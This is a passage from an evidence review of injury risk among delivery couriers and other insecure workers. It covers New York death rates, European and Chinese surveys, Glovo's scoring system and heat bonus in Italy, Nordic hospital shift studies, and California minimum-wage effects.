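Counts of deaths don't depend on who answers a survey. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection estimated that 36 of every 100,000 full-time couriers who worked without a car died each year, compared with seven of every 100,000 workers in construction, historically the city's deadliest industry.

The estimate for couriers is based on 18 deaths between January 2021 and June 2022. Because there were so few, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 21 to 57 per 100,000, even when it accounts only for random variation. The construction figure is based on 13 deaths in 2020, and its interval is about 4 to 12. The intervals do not overlap, so the couriers' rate was very probably higher, but there are too few deaths to put the difference at exactly five times.

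No official register of courier deaths existed, so the city searched news reports and social media and asked advocates and its transport department. It probably missed some deaths. The hours used to calculate the rate of 36 include people who delivered on foot, who presumably face less danger from traffic, although the figure is usually described as a rate for two-wheeled couriers. The rate also covers couriers employed by restaurants. Of the 33 deaths the city found from 2020 to October 2022, 11 were of app couriers and five were of restaurant employees. The city could not tell which group the other 17 belonged to.

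The death rate is good evidence that delivering meals in New York was dangerous, but it can't show whether apps made the job more dangerous than restaurants did, or whether couriers with no other income died more often than the rest. Robbers killed five of the 33 couriers who died. A dispatch system might affect the risk of robbery through where and when it sends people, but robberies have little to do with riding too fast.

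### Injuries in other countries

Surveys elsewhere also find that many couriers get hurt, but the figures depend heavily on the question:

| Place and date | Event counted | Share of couriers |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2022 | Serious injury at work, ever | 21.9% |
| Milan, 2022 | Road accident | 39% |
| Paris and Bordeaux, published 2026 | Accident at work, ever | More than half |
| Paris, October 2025 | Accident with injury, past 12 months | 16% |
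| Lyon, October 2025 | Accident with injury, past 12 months | 13% |

The Milan figure comes from interviews with 240 riders at their gathering points. *Occupational Safety and Health of Riders Working for Digital Food Delivery Platforms* links accidents among these riders to vehicle type, fatigue and the number of deliveries per day. The last two depend on how much a person works, as in New York.

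The French surveys are the most recent. For *Étude sur les livreurs des plateformes de livraison instantanée*, Vernet, Dablanc and colleagues (2026) interviewed about 500 riders in Paris and about 500 in Lyon. They asked about the previous 12 months, which avoids most of the problems of asking about a whole career. Nearly three-quarters of the injured riders had been unable to work for at least a day, and 24% of injured riders in Paris had spent at least one night in hospital.

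Many riders in France rent an account from someone registered with the platform, often because they lack the papers to open their own. They lose part of their earnings to the account holder and can hardly complain to the platform, so they probably have very little power to refuse. In Paris, 75% of the riders said they rented an account, compared with 21% in Lyon. Parisian riders were also more likely to work over ten hours a day (41% vs. 30%) and to have removed the speed limiter from an electric or motorised vehicle (33% vs. 10%).

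Despite all this, the Parisian riders' injury figure was only three percentage points higher than Lyon's, a gap that could be chance in samples of this size. One reason may be that 46% of the Parisian riders had been delivering for a year or less, so many had not been at risk for the full 12 months. Lyon's riders also used more petrol-powered scooters and motorcycles. By another measure, dependence hardly differed between the cities, since 72% of riders in Paris and 70% in Lyon said they could not find other work. It would be far better to compare renters with account holders in the same city than to compare two cities.

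Bousmah, Poperl and colleagues (2026) surveyed delivery riders in Paris and Bordeaux for *Santé et conditions de vie et de travail des livreurs des plateformes*. Three-quarters of the riders used someone else's account, and the average working week was 63 hours. Those who rented accounts were especially likely to say that delivery work had damaged their health, and they had more psychosomatic complaints. This is evidence of unequal harm, but the harm includes more than crashes. Nine in ten riders without a residence permit said they would give up full-time delivery if they got one, so few of them can have chosen the work for its freedom.

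The gap in injuries between riders who depend on platform income and other riders appears to be smaller in China than in New York. Laskaris and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jing and colleagues that found 23% higher odds of injury among dependent riders. Odds exaggerate differences when an outcome is common. If 20% of the other riders had been injured, 23% higher odds would mean that 23.5% of dependent riders had been, a prevalence ratio of just under 1.2. Jing and colleagues also found that workload explained part of the link, which fits the idea that dependent riders are injured more often largely because they work more. A survey in Guangzhou found a median working week of 63 hours, the same as the French average.

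Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, reviewed 47 sources and found that most of the research surveyed riders only once and relied on what they reported about their work. Few studies compared full-time riders with those who take orders when they choose. This gap is surprising because China has the world's largest delivery workforce.

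Official reports can also mislead about trends. In New South Wales, Australia, incidents involving food couriers reported to the safety regulator rose from one in 2017 to 19 in the first half of 2020, according to *Work health and safety of food delivery workers in the gig economy* (Convery, Morse and colleagues, 2020). But the number of couriers was also growing quickly, and awareness that such incidents could be reported was probably growing too. The 2017 figure is also too low to be a believable baseline. France has no official statistics on couriers' accidents, and a count of 17 deaths between 2019 and 2023 comes from press articles.

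### Employed and self-employed couriers

A British study gives some support to the claim, sometimes made by trade unions and campaigners, that self-employed couriers are injured about twice as often as employed ones. Wray (2026), in *Platform work is dangerous*, a manual for the European Trade Union Confederation, bases the claim on this study and a French one, but the French study probably did not compare these two groups.

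In the British study, published in 2022, Nicola Christie and Heather Ward surveyed 319 people who delivered hot food by motorcycle, some working through platforms and others employed by restaurants. The European Transport Safety Council's summary, *Road collisions more likely for takeaway riders in the gig economy* (2022), reports that 11% of the platform riders and 6% of the employed riders had been in a collision that injured someone. The injured person could be the rider or anyone else involved, so these are not injury rates for riders.

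If the two groups were the same size, the percentages would represent about 18 and 10 riders, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The gap was much larger for collisions that damaged the motorcycle, which 25% of platform riders and 7% of the other group reported, so platform riders probably did crash more often. But these percentages don't account for hours ridden, and platform riders may have spent longer on the road.

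The survey also suggests that both the employer and the contract make a difference. Platform riders were more likely to say that time pressure made them speed (56%, compared with 39%) and that their phone distracted them (57%, compared with 21%). Wray adds that one company with employed riders warned them to slow down if they arrived sooner than its system had predicted. A platform could use its own arrival estimates in the same way without employing its riders.

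*Assessment of the health risks to digital platform-based food delivery workers* (2025), an opinion from ANSES, France's health and safety agency, reports that 26.4% of all riders in a Paris survey, and 46.2% of the self-employed ones, had had an accident while delivering. The 26.4% includes self-employed riders, so it is not the rate for employees. Both figures count accidents whether or not anyone was hurt.

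In *Etude 2022 sur les livreurs des plateformes à Paris* (Dablanc, Aguilera and colleagues, 2022), at least 43% of the riders surveyed must have been outside the self-employed group. The share who had ever had an accident was 46.2% among self-employed riders and 26.4% in the whole sample. Even if no other rider had ever had an accident, self-employed riders could have made up at most 57% of the sample (26.4 / 46.2).

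They are unlikely to have been mainly employees. In an earlier survey in the same series, LVMT (2020), a French transport research laboratory, found that almost no Parisian riders were employees. According to a presentation from Université Gustave Eiffel, an estimated 40–50% of riders were renting accounts in 2022. The comparison was therefore probably between riders with their own registration and riders using someone else's.

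If so, the French figures are unexpected, because the less secure group reported fewer accidents. Account renters may have been newer to the work, with less time to have had an accident, or more reluctant to tell an interviewer about one. Either explanation would make the survey a poor guide to their true risk. The survey cannot support the claim that self-employment doubles a courier's chance of injury.

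Observing riders in the street avoids relying on their memories. In Brisbane, researchers from the Queensland University of Technology watched 2,274 delivery riders and 1,127 private cyclists. About 24% of the riders and cyclists who met a red light rode through it, and QUT (2022) reports that being a delivery rider had little direct influence on this. Contractors were more likely than employed riders to have a phone visible. These results suggest that couriers may not ride much more recklessly than other cyclists at any given moment, although they spend far more time in traffic.

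Employment also does not always give couriers more power to refuse orders. Mao, Tian and Liu (2025) explain in *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China* that riders in China with labour contracts are not allowed to refuse assigned orders, although they can pass up to three a day to colleagues. Crowdsourced riders can refuse orders, but the system then sends them fewer. Comparing injuries between these groups would therefore not separate the effect of a contract's protections from the effect of losing the freedom to refuse.

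Mao and colleagues surveyed 1,092 riders about work-related illness, not injury. Longer hours and more deliveries were associated with more illness, and the association was stronger among riders who were their family's main earner, which fits the idea that dependence on the job makes heavy work more harmful. But the association was also stronger among part-time riders, who would usually be considered less dependent.

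### Injuries and dispatch records

These surveys best support the conclusion that couriers who rely on delivery for their living are more likely to get hurt than those who do it on the side. Much of the difference seems to come from longer hours and, in New York, from more dangerous vehicles. Low pay per delivery could well contribute to this inequality, but it could arise even if the software offered every courier the same jobs.

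Several things could explain the part of the New York gap that remains after adjustment. Dependent couriers might accept night or bad-weather deliveries that others decline, or ride faster because they need one more order. The software might also offer them more of the dangerous jobs. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a questionnaire that asks only about income, hours, vehicle and injuries. Laskaris and colleagues also point out that they could not separate the risks of app-based work from those of delivering food in general, because everyone they surveyed worked for a platform.

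Each survey invitation contained a personal link, so New York City could match a courier's answers to their trips, payments and logins in the last quarter of 2021. Researchers could have used those records to test whether dependent couriers made more deliveries per hour or more deliveries late at night. Laskaris and colleagues used only the survey answers, and the city had agreed not to disclose the companies' confidential data.

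The same records suggest that dispatch software could learn more about which couriers accept offers in New York than at Meituan, where couriers seldom declined them. While waiting for work, New York's couriers received an offer every four minutes on average and accepted one every 11 minutes, or a little over a third of offers. Some of the unaccepted offers probably went to couriers who were busy on another app.

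Even with a full log of offers, researchers would need injury records from the same period, because an injury from 2019 is little evidence of the effect of offers made in late 2021. Account renting would also make it harder to match injured riders to offers in Paris, where the platform records most trips under the name of someone other than the rider.

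## Interviews about turning down dangerous work

The injury surveys missed what happens when a courier declines a job, slows down or logs off in bad conditions, but interviewers can ask about it. Many couriers say they lose future work. Company documents confirm some of these penalties, while couriers infer others from what happens to them afterwards.

### Couriers' accounts of penalties

Human Rights Watch interviewed dozens of platform workers for *Algorithms of Exploitation*, in countries including Kenya, Lebanon, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Its researchers met many of them through unions and workers' groups. Susan, a driver in Nairobi, said her rating falls when she cancels or doesn't accept trips, so she accepts trips to places where she feels unsafe. Platforms have suspended her several times, and she fears a permanent block. In her account, she does not link any particular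 suspension to a refused trip.

Couriers who slow down can also get fewer orders. For *Delivery app workers*, Camargo and Lucca (2025) interviewed 100 couriers, almost all men, in Campinas, Brazil. They began at a spot where couriers wait for orders and asked each one to introduce others, eventually covering three shopping centres. One courier had ten minutes for each delivery and said that repeated lateness, even because of rain or traffic, lowered his score and brought him fewer orders. Couriers also stayed logged in while they waited, to avoid penalties.

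Ravi, a courier in Delhi, told Human Rights Watch that his company threatened to cut couriers' earnings and fine them if they took longer than ten minutes. He broke his arm after braking hard while rushing to complete an order. In January 2026, after nationwide protests, India's government moved to restrict ten-minute delivery guarantees.

Stopping for safety can look bad to customers, who follow the courier on a map. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 couriers and 23 customers in China through social media. Some customers took a stationary dot as a sign of laziness, and couriers chose routes that would look right on the map over more practical ones. A courier who pulls over in heavy rain could therefore attract a complaint, although the study did not measure how often this happens.

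Couriers without legal papers are even less able to object. For *Safety, identity, and inequity at the last mile* (2026), Useche, Llamazares and colleagues approached about 40 bicycle couriers on the street in several Spanish cities and interviewed 20. Twelve had no regular immigration papers, and most worked through someone else's account. One of them said he could not report an incident because "officially, I don't exist". A better complaints procedure would do little for him unless he could use it without revealing who he was.

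Drivers who fear losing their accounts may also hide crashes. In India, a driver told Kumar and Narayanan that one platform deactivates drivers when customers complain about an accident, even if someone else caused it. If that is right, the platform's own records may understate the danger.

### Dangers that couriers discover too late

Couriers can only turn down a dangerous job if they recognise the danger in time, and they may not see how an order is packaged until they reach the counter. Graeme, a bicycle courier in Scotland, received an order of hot coffee without protective packaging. He told Human Rights Watch that he wanted to phone the platform and say he couldn't take it, but nobody answered.

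Drivers who learn of a danger after accepting a trip have to cancel, and they can be penalised more for this than for declining at the start. Elie, who drives for Uber in Lebanon, showed Human Rights Watch the requirements for the top tier of its reward scheme. Drivers must cancel no more than 4% of trips over three months and keep their rating above 4.9 out of 5. Someone with 300 trips in that time could cancel 12, or about one a week. Drivers in the top tier get shorter unpaid waits and priority for certain rides. They can lose these benefits by cancelling too often, but the requirements Elie described include no limit on declined offers.

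Refusing a job may also raise the pay for another courier. Arjun, a courier in Edinburgh, said that if he cancels a £3 order, the rider next to him may get it for £3.50 or £4. Platforms may therefore pay a premium for unpopular jobs, as the theory of compensating differentials predicts, but couriers who accept straight away do not receive it.

### Glovo's scoring system

Italy's data protection regulator, Garante Privacy, began investigating the Spanish delivery platform Glovo after Sebastian Galassi, one of its couriers, died in a road crash during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out what Glovo told inspectors, including the unusually detailed explanation it had to give of its penalties.

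Glovo said refusing orders never affected a courier's score, future orders or account. Its software listed "many reassignments" among the possible reasons for blocking an account, but the company said it did not use this reason in Italy and had asked for it to be switched off there. A courier who had heard about the setting, perhaps from riders in another country, could reasonably have believed that refusing orders was risky.

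Even if refusals had no direct effect on the score, the scoring system rewarded couriers for working when Glovo needed them. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work at times of high demand 17%, and turning up for booked shifts 5%. A courier who declined an order and then waited for the next one might deliver fewer that day, which could lower the score. The high-demand periods totalled six hours a week, usually at dinner on Saturday and Sunday, so a courier who stayed at home on one stormy Saturday evening would miss half of that week's high-demand hours.

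The system also scored couriers relative to others in the same city. If the lowest score was 4 and the highest was 5, it stretched that range to 0 to 5, so a gap of 0.1 became 0.5. A courier who logged off in a storm would therefore fall behind if the others kept riding, but relative scores would hardly change if everyone stayed at home.

Couriers with higher scores could book shifts earlier, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024), an Italian professional news service. The regulator found that Glovo had not given couriers the required means to contest such automated decisions. Glovo said, however, that couriers could cancel a booked shift without penalty until one minute before it started, which would have made it easy to avoid a last-minute storm.

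Glovo abolished shift bookings and the score in May 2025. LaPresse's *Work Glovo in court rider shift data deleted for privacy* (2026) reports that Glovo's general manager for Italy told a Milan court in January 2026 that it had also deleted its records of couriers' shifts. The company said its privacy officer had instructed it to do so. Without those records, researchers would struggle to find out whether couriers who avoided dangerous evenings got worse shifts afterwards.

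### Extra pay for extreme heat

In the summer of 2025, Glovo offered couriers in Italy a bonus of 2% for deliveries at 32–36°C and 8% above 40°C. For temperatures in between, the bonus was 6% according to *Glovo pauses heat bonuses for Italian food delivery workers after backlash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), but 4% according to *The heat and the long working summer of riders, drivers, farm workers* (Casadei, 2025). The bonus came to a few euro cents per delivery, according to the Reuters report *Italy* (Pollina, 2025).

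Glovo said the bonus was to help couriers buy water, sunscreen and rehydration salts. But it planned to pay the bonus in mid-September, so couriers would have had to use their own money to buy water in July. A bonus that rises with the temperature also rewards couriers for working in the hottest hours.

Unions said the bonus encouraged couriers to take risks, and they wanted Glovo to stop deliveries during the hottest hours instead. On 3 July, Glovo announced that it had suspended the bonus throughout Italy. It also stopped afternoon deliveries in Piedmont to comply with a local order. Casadei points out that Glovo first responded to the criticism by suspending the bonus rather than deliveries.

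Five days later, a Milan judge ordered Glovo to consult a safety representative for couriers in Palermo and Trapani and to supply protective equipment. The company then offered 10 cents per delivery for water at 32°C or above, plus small sums for salts and a bottle. In August, the Tribunale di Milano (2025) ruled these measures inadequate. The judge raised the water payment to 30 cents, lowered the threshold to 25°C, and told Glovo to provide hats, sunglasses, sunscreen, thermal bottles and salts. In December, the Tribunale di Milano (2025) upheld the representative's underlying claim.

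By the judge's figures, even 30 cents per delivery does not cover the cost of water. Couriers need about a litre an hour in the heat, and a chilled half-litre bottle costs about €1, so an hour's water costs about €2. The payment comes to 60 cents an hour in the daytime, when couriers typically make two deliveries an hour, and at most €1.50 in the evening, when they make four or five. Couriers who refill a bottle from a tap would spend less.

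The judge thought that a small, flat payment was unlikely to encourage couriers to work at the hottest times. This seems right, because most summer deliveries in Sicily probably meet the 25°C threshold, so a courier has little to gain by choosing the early afternoon over the evening. Glovo's original bonus, by contrast, paid more for the same delivery at 41°C than at 31°C.

Paying couriers to deliver in dangerous heat compensates those who would have worked anyway, but it may also lead others to work who would have stayed at home. Roberta Turi, a leader of the CGIL union, objected to the second effect, saying it was unacceptable to offer "fragile migrant gig workers" money to ride in higher temperatures, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*.

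The bonus was probably too small to be the reason many of the couriers who most needed money worked in the heat. *'You have to work'* (eNCA, 2026) reports that couriers in Rome often earn €30–70 for a ten-hour shift. On those earnings, Glovo's bonus would have been worth between 60 cents and €5.60 a day, even if every delivery took place in the heat. A courier who can't do without the €30 will work whether or not the bonus adds 60 cents. The bonus was more likely to persuade a courier who could almost afford to stay at home.

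If so, withdrawing the bonus while deliveries continued left the neediest couriers working in the same heat for slightly less money. Stopping deliveries would protect them better but cost them more. Glovo told the court that 75% of deliveries took place in the evening. A courier whose work followed the same pattern might lose up to a quarter of the day's pay (€7.50–17.50 on the Rome figures) if daytime deliveries stopped. Paying couriers for the hours lost to heat stoppages would avoid this choice between income and safety.

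Glovo also argued that nobody had to work in the hottest hours and that staying offline had no consequences. The judge replied that this freedom risked being a "mere abstraction" for workers whose pay barely supported their families. On this view, couriers may be unable to refuse work even when the software doesn't penalize them for refusing. The judge based this on couriers' pay, not on evidence of which couriers worked in the heat.

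Some platforms have since chosen to pause work rather than offer bonuses. In July 2026, Uber Eats and Deliveroo said they would impose afternoon breaks in parts of France under severe heat warnings, although high temperatures had not yet triggered any, according to eNCA's *Uber Eats, Deliveroo say they will give French drivers a break* (2026). Catalonia's labour inspectorate has proposed fining Glovo for keeping couriers on the streets during a heat alert that month, Catalan News' *Labor Inspectorate proposes fine for Glovo for keeping couriers on streets* (2026) reports. The fine could reach €49,180, according to Qué!'s *Las claves del expediente a Glovo* (2026).

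### Warehouse workers

Warehouse pickers can rarely decline a task, but they can slow down or complain. The Senate HELP Committee reported that slowing down at Amazon could trigger an automatic warning.

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years observing Amazon warehouse workers' online communities and interviewing 16 workers. They found gaps between the work people did and the work the tracking system recorded, which required human intervention to sort out. A picker who takes extra time over an awkward box could face the same difficulty, because the scanner records the delay but not the reason.

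Workers sometimes hurry for reasons other than fear. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where people made a game of beating their quotas. Burawoy thought they worked hard partly because winning was satisfying and made the day less tedious, so coercion and extra pay did not fully explain their effort. Some warehouse workers might speed up for similar reasons. They could still get hurt, but their speed alone wouldn't show that they lacked the power to slow down.

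A British union representative told Zanoni and colleagues that agency workers have more to lose by complaining. Cheon and Erickson cite earlier research that found tracking technology especially effective on workers who aren't used to stable jobs and have few alternatives. The same warning for slowness could therefore put more pressure on a temp than on a permanent colleague.

It is hard to check whether agencies punish complaints, because an agency may stop offering shifts without putting anything in writing, whereas a platform creates a record when it blocks an account. A temp who complains about a heavy pallet and gets no work the next week may have been punished, or the warehouse may have had fewer orders.

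Some of the people Kumar and Narayanan interviewed in India described warehouse targets that made no allowance for flooding or heat. An executive at a dark store, a small warehouse for rapid deliveries, preferred human workers to robots, partly because machines can't be pushed to work faster.

### Couriers who value the work

Many couriers like the freedom that platforms offer. In Campinas, 48% named flexibility and autonomy, including not having a boss, among the good sides of the job. But 77% of the same sample had had at least one accident at work, so some of those who valued this freedom must have had accidents.

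Some couriers use that freedom to protect themselves. Couriers in Spain told Useche and colleagues that they slowed down in the rain or coordinated breaks. Couriers in New York accepted only a little over a third of offers, so declining an ordinary offer evidently did not put them out of work. The city's figures do not show whether the couriers who depended most on the work declined as freely as others.

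Couriers can also make refusal more effective by acting together. In Delhi, Kumar and Narayanan saw couriers strike over pay by switching off their accounts. Some joined although their own pay had not been cut, and the company eventually raised its rates. Couriers could use the same tactic to refuse unsafe work, such as riding through a flood, and a platform would find it harder to pass the orders to someone more desperate.

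An electrician told Kumar and Narayanan about handing out visiting cards to find work, without success, before joining a platform. Platform work allowed the electrician to support a family and pay off debts. People in this position may feel unable to refuse a job even if they are much better off than before.

Some evidence suggests that software can make the work safer. One person Kumar and Narayanan interviewed said that some platforms automatically log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. This could especially help drivers who can't afford to stop, although they might switch to another app. Cheon and Erickson cite research in which monitoring made women in gig work feel safer.

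It is less clear whether workers find software fairer than a supervisor. Many of the Indian workers thought that people, such as a team leader or "a team in Bangalore", decided how to distribute orders and pay, so their complaints about unfairness were partly about human managers. Interviewers would have to explain how the system worked before asking workers to compare it with a supervisor.

### Frequency and cause

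These interviews show that some workers accept dangerous jobs because they expect to lose work if they refuse, but they don't show how common this is. Interviewers who recruit on the street or at waiting areas miss anyone who has quit or is staying home because of the weather. Those who recruit through unions may hear more complaints than average. Camargo and Lucca's interviews lasted only 8 to 15 minutes, and couriers worried about missing orders while they talked. Percentages from such samples apply only to the people interviewed.

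Couriers can also mistake bad luck for a penalty. If offers arrived at random at New York's average rate of one every four minutes, about 5% of waits would last longer than 12 minutes. A courier who declined 20 offers would have a 64% chance of waiting that long after at least one of them, even if the software ignored refusals. The courier might naturally remember that wait as a punishment.

Couriers could just as easily miss a real penalty. If declining an order reduced a courier's later offers by 5%, ordinary variation from day to day would hide the drop. A courier could decline orders for months and sincerely report no penalty.

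A false belief about penalties can still cause injuries, because a courier who wrongly expects to lose orders may ride through a storm just as one who really would lose them does. The platform could correct a false belief by making clear that refusals have no effect and letting couriers check their own records, but if the penalty is real, it would have to change the rule. Neither step would help much if couriers accept because the rent is due, since they would still need the money from that delivery.

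## Injuries after changes in shifts and pay

Researchers can estimate how much a different rota or rate of pay would change a worker's chance of getting hurt by following the same people, or the same kinds of job, while conditions change. Interviews can show why a courier rides through a storm, but they can't provide this estimate. Studies that follow these changes work best for shifts, because payrolls record when each one starts and ends, and for minimum pay, because legal increases take effect on a known date. The best shift studies come from Nordic hospitals, so their results may not fully apply to warehouses.

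### Long shifts and night work

Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, studied 18,700 Finnish hospital employees who had an injury between 2000 and 2015, using a case-crossover design, which compares each person with themselves at different times. If a nurse slipped on a Thursday, the researchers compared the nurse's shift that day with the same nurse's shift on an earlier Thursday, usually the week before. A person's strength, contract and attitude to risk hardly change in a week, so they can't explain a difference between the two days.

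Two Danish studies instead compare different people with each other. *Risk of injury after evening and night work* (Nielsen, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) matched the shifts of 69,200 employees, most of them in hospitals, with emergency-room visits and deaths. *Permanent night work and risk of injuries* (Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues, 2026) followed 192,711 hospital employees and grouped them by their mix of shifts over the previous year. The table gives the main results as ratios, where 1 means no difference.

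| Study | Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Härmä and colleagues | Shifts of 12 hours or more, same person | 1.23 | 1.06 to 1.42 |
| Härmä and colleagues | Workday after a night shift, same person | 1.33 | 1.17 to 1.52 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Week with night work or only day work, all staff | 1.33 | 1.25 to 1.41 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | The same, only among people who work both | 1.10 | 1.01 to 1.20 |
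| Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues | Rotating day, evening and night shifts or permanent nights | 1.37 | 1.28 to 1.47 |

The extra working hours alone could explain the Finnish result for long shifts. A 12-hour shift has 50% more working hours than an eight-hour one, so it should produce more injuries even if every hour is equally dangerous. About 29% of the Finnish injuries happened on the way to or from work, and a longer shift doesn't lengthen the journey. Allowing for this, the extra hours would add about 35%, which is more than the 23% in the study. So the figures give no evidence that the later hours were riskier, although a review that Härmä and colleagues cite found that risk rises after the ninth hour.

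A worker who agrees to stay four hours longer is more likely to get hurt that day. But a hospital that covers 24 hours with two long shifts instead of three ordinary ones would not necessarily have more injuries. Each long shift has 1.23 times the risk of an ordinary shift, so two long shifts have 2.46 times that risk, while three ordinary shifts have 3 times.

Finnish employees were more likely than at other times to get hurt on the workday after a night shift, but not on the night shift itself (0.98). This distinction is slightly uncertain because night shifts cross midnight and the study assigns injuries to calendar dates.

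Nielsen and colleagues found 33% more injuries among people whose week included night work than among people who had worked only days. The gap shrank to 10% when the comparison was limited to employees who do both. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from other differences between night and day workers, such as the jobs they do, rather than night work itself.

In a study by Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues, permanent night workers had 105 injuries per 1,000 people a year, compared with 142 among people who rotated between days, evenings and nights. The researchers had expected permanent night workers to have the most injuries, but after adjustment for age, sex and job type, their risk was about the same as that of permanent day workers. One explanation is that the body clock partly adapts to steady nights but can't adapt to a rota that keeps changing. Another is that people who cope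 badly with nights give them up, so those who remain are unusually resilient. The gap between rotating shifts and permanent nights was 37% among all workers in the study but 20% among nurses alone, who do more similar work. The study also counts injuries at home, on the reasoning that people are still tired there.

If variable schedules are the problem, temps could be worse off than permanent night staff. A temp who fills gaps in other people's rotas presumably works a mix of early, late and night shifts more often than a steady run of nights.

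### Short rests and short notice

European law generally entitles employees to 11 hours of rest between working days. Hospital staff often get less, typically when a morning shift follows an evening one. The evidence on whether this causes injuries is mixed. Härmä and colleagues found no clear link, although they cite Danish payroll research that found one.

The Finnish null result is weak evidence against an effect. Nearly 47% of the sample had at least one rest of under 11 hours in a 30-day period, yet the weekly analysis lists only 74 people who had one in the week before their injury. Those counts are hard to reconcile, and 74 people are too few to rule out a large effect. The estimated ratio for two short rests in the week was 1.40, with an interval from 0.68 to 2.89.

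*Associations between shift work characteristics and work-related accidents and dozing off* (Kysnes, Harris and colleagues, 2026) matched the 2020 payroll records of 1,195 Norwegian healthcare workers to their answers about how often in the past year they had been responsible for an accident at work that harmed them. Each extra short rest between shifts was associated with 2.1% more of these accidents, and each extra shift of 12 hours or more with 20% more. Night shifts were not linked to accidents, but people who worked more of them dozed off more often at work and while driving to or from it.

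The 20% figure is too large to be the effect of a single shift. The average respondent reported 0.19 such accidents over about 159 shifts, or one every 835 shifts. A 20% increase would add 0.038 accidents, as many as the average respondent had in about 30 shifts. The few people who worked long shifts probably differed in some other way, such as working on understaffed wards. By the same arithmetic, a short rest would add as many accidents as the average respondent had in about three shifts, which still looks high.

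Short notice is a separate problem from short rest. A worker who learns on Monday of a night shift on Tuesday may have 24 hours between shifts but no chance to sleep beforehand or arrange childcare. The Finnish payroll data contain both the draft rota and the final one, so researchers could test whether injuries are more common on shifts that changed late. Härmä and colleagues analysed the length and timing of shifts but did not examine late changes.

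Predictable-scheduling laws, which make employers post rotas in advance and pay extra for late changes, could provide another test. Researchers could compare injury claims per hour worked before and after such a law, both in the jobs it covers and in similar jobs nearby that it doesn't. Asking workers about sleep, income and satisfaction would not be enough, because they can be happier with a predictable rota and still lift the same pallets at night.

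### Who works these shifts

The evidence that temps get more night work, irregular hours and late notice than permanent staff comes from warehouse interviews by Zanoni and colleagues. The studies that measure injuries leave out many of the least secure workers. For example, Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues excluded periods in which someone worked under 900 hours a year, which removes most people who work only occasional shifts. The claim that insecure workers get hurt more *because of* their shifts therefore combines results from different groups of workers.

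The hospital figures can suggest how big the effect might be. If temps worked 12-hour shifts on 30% of their days and permanent staff on 10%, a ratio of 1.23 would give temps 1 + 0.30 × 0.23, or 1.069, times the injuries they would have on ordinary shifts, and permanent staff 1.023 times, a gap of under 5% between the groups. If every temp rotated through days, evenings and nights and every permanent employee worked steady nights, the gap would be 37%, based on the Danish ratio. Both gaps are smaller than the 66% gap in Washington State's compensation claims for 2016 to 2021.

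So shifts could explain some of the gap between temps and permanent staff, but probably not most of it, unless tiredness is much more dangerous in a warehouse than in a hospital. It may be, since a tired forklift driver can do more damage than a tired medical secretary, though nurses also lift people and handle needles.

### Scheduling software with safety advice

In Finland, ward heads draw up these hospital rotas in a program called Titania, usually for three weeks at a time. An optional tool in the program checks a rota against recommendations on matters such as rest, consecutive nights and shift length. The ward head can then change the rota or leave it as it is.

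In *The association between the use of shift schedule evaluation tool*, Shiri, Turunen and colleagues (2023) tested whether people had fewer injuries on wards that used a tool for evaluating shift schedules. They followed between 24,000 and 29,000 healthcare shift workers a year from 2015 to 2018. The share whose ward head had used the tool rose from 45% to 88%.

Overall, workplace injuries affected 2.46% of employees a year on wards that used the tool and 2.57% on wards that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.85 to 1.03). Sprains, strains and dislocations were about 12% less likely on wards that used the tool. Among city employees, who worked mostly in primary and elderly care, workplace injuries of any kind were 17% less likely (odds ratio 0.83, interval 0.69 to 0.99). There was no difference in the specialist hospitals.

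City ward heads spent about three times as long using the tool, so the pattern fits the idea that it works when people use it properly. But the researchers compared many types of injury in several groups, so a few differences would appear by chance. Ward heads also chose whether to use the tool, and those who did may have been more careful managers in other ways. Shiri and colleagues attribute only part of the reduction in sprains to better schedules, with about 13% due to granting more of the shifts employees requested and 10% to more single days off. Injury rates across the whole sample stayed flat while use of the tool nearly doubled.

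Still, this evidence is unusual because it connects scheduling software to recorded injuries, and the results are mildly favourable. They make it harder to argue that scheduling software must harm workers. But the tool was designed to improve working hours, whereas warehouse planning systems are designed to keep headcount close to demand, so the Finnish results are a poor guide to the effects of those systems. The researchers also excluded anyone with fewer than 31 shifts in a year, so the results provide little evidence about people with the weakest contracts.

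Randomly choosing which wards get better rotas would remove the doubt about whether careful managers explain the results. A Norwegian hospital randomly assigned some of 66 units to a schedule with fewer short rests between shifts for six months. According to *Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns*, the average number of short rests fell from 13.2 to 6.7 in those units, and from 13.2 to 12.0 in the others. Symptoms of insomnia improved slightly. A companion paper, *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence*, covers time off sick.

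The trial measured how schedules affected sleep, but the effect of sleep on injuries is still inferred. A single hospital is too small to test that effect. The researchers invited 2,674 employees of the units to the survey. At the Finnish rate of about 2.5 workplace injuries per 100 people a year, these employees would have had around 33 injuries in six months, split between the two groups. Halving the risk in one group would prevent about eight injuries, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

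### California's minimum wage

Changes in pay affect far more workers at once, so researchers can study injuries directly. *Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries* (Davies, Park and Stansbury, 2026) examines workers' compensation claims across California from 2000 to 2019. The state raised its minimum wage several times in that period, and cities such as San Francisco and San Jose set higher minimums.

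The researchers compared jobs that pay close to the minimum wage with jobs that don't, in places where the minimum rose by different amounts, because a simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose that, after a city raises its minimum wage, injuries rise by 9% among its cooks and 3% among cooks elsewhere, and by 1% among its accountants and 2% among accountants elsewhere. The rise is 6 points larger for the city's cooks than for other cooks, and 1 point smaller for its accountants than for other accountants. The estimated effect on cooks is the difference, 7 points, which leaves out anything that affects all cooks or everyone in the city.

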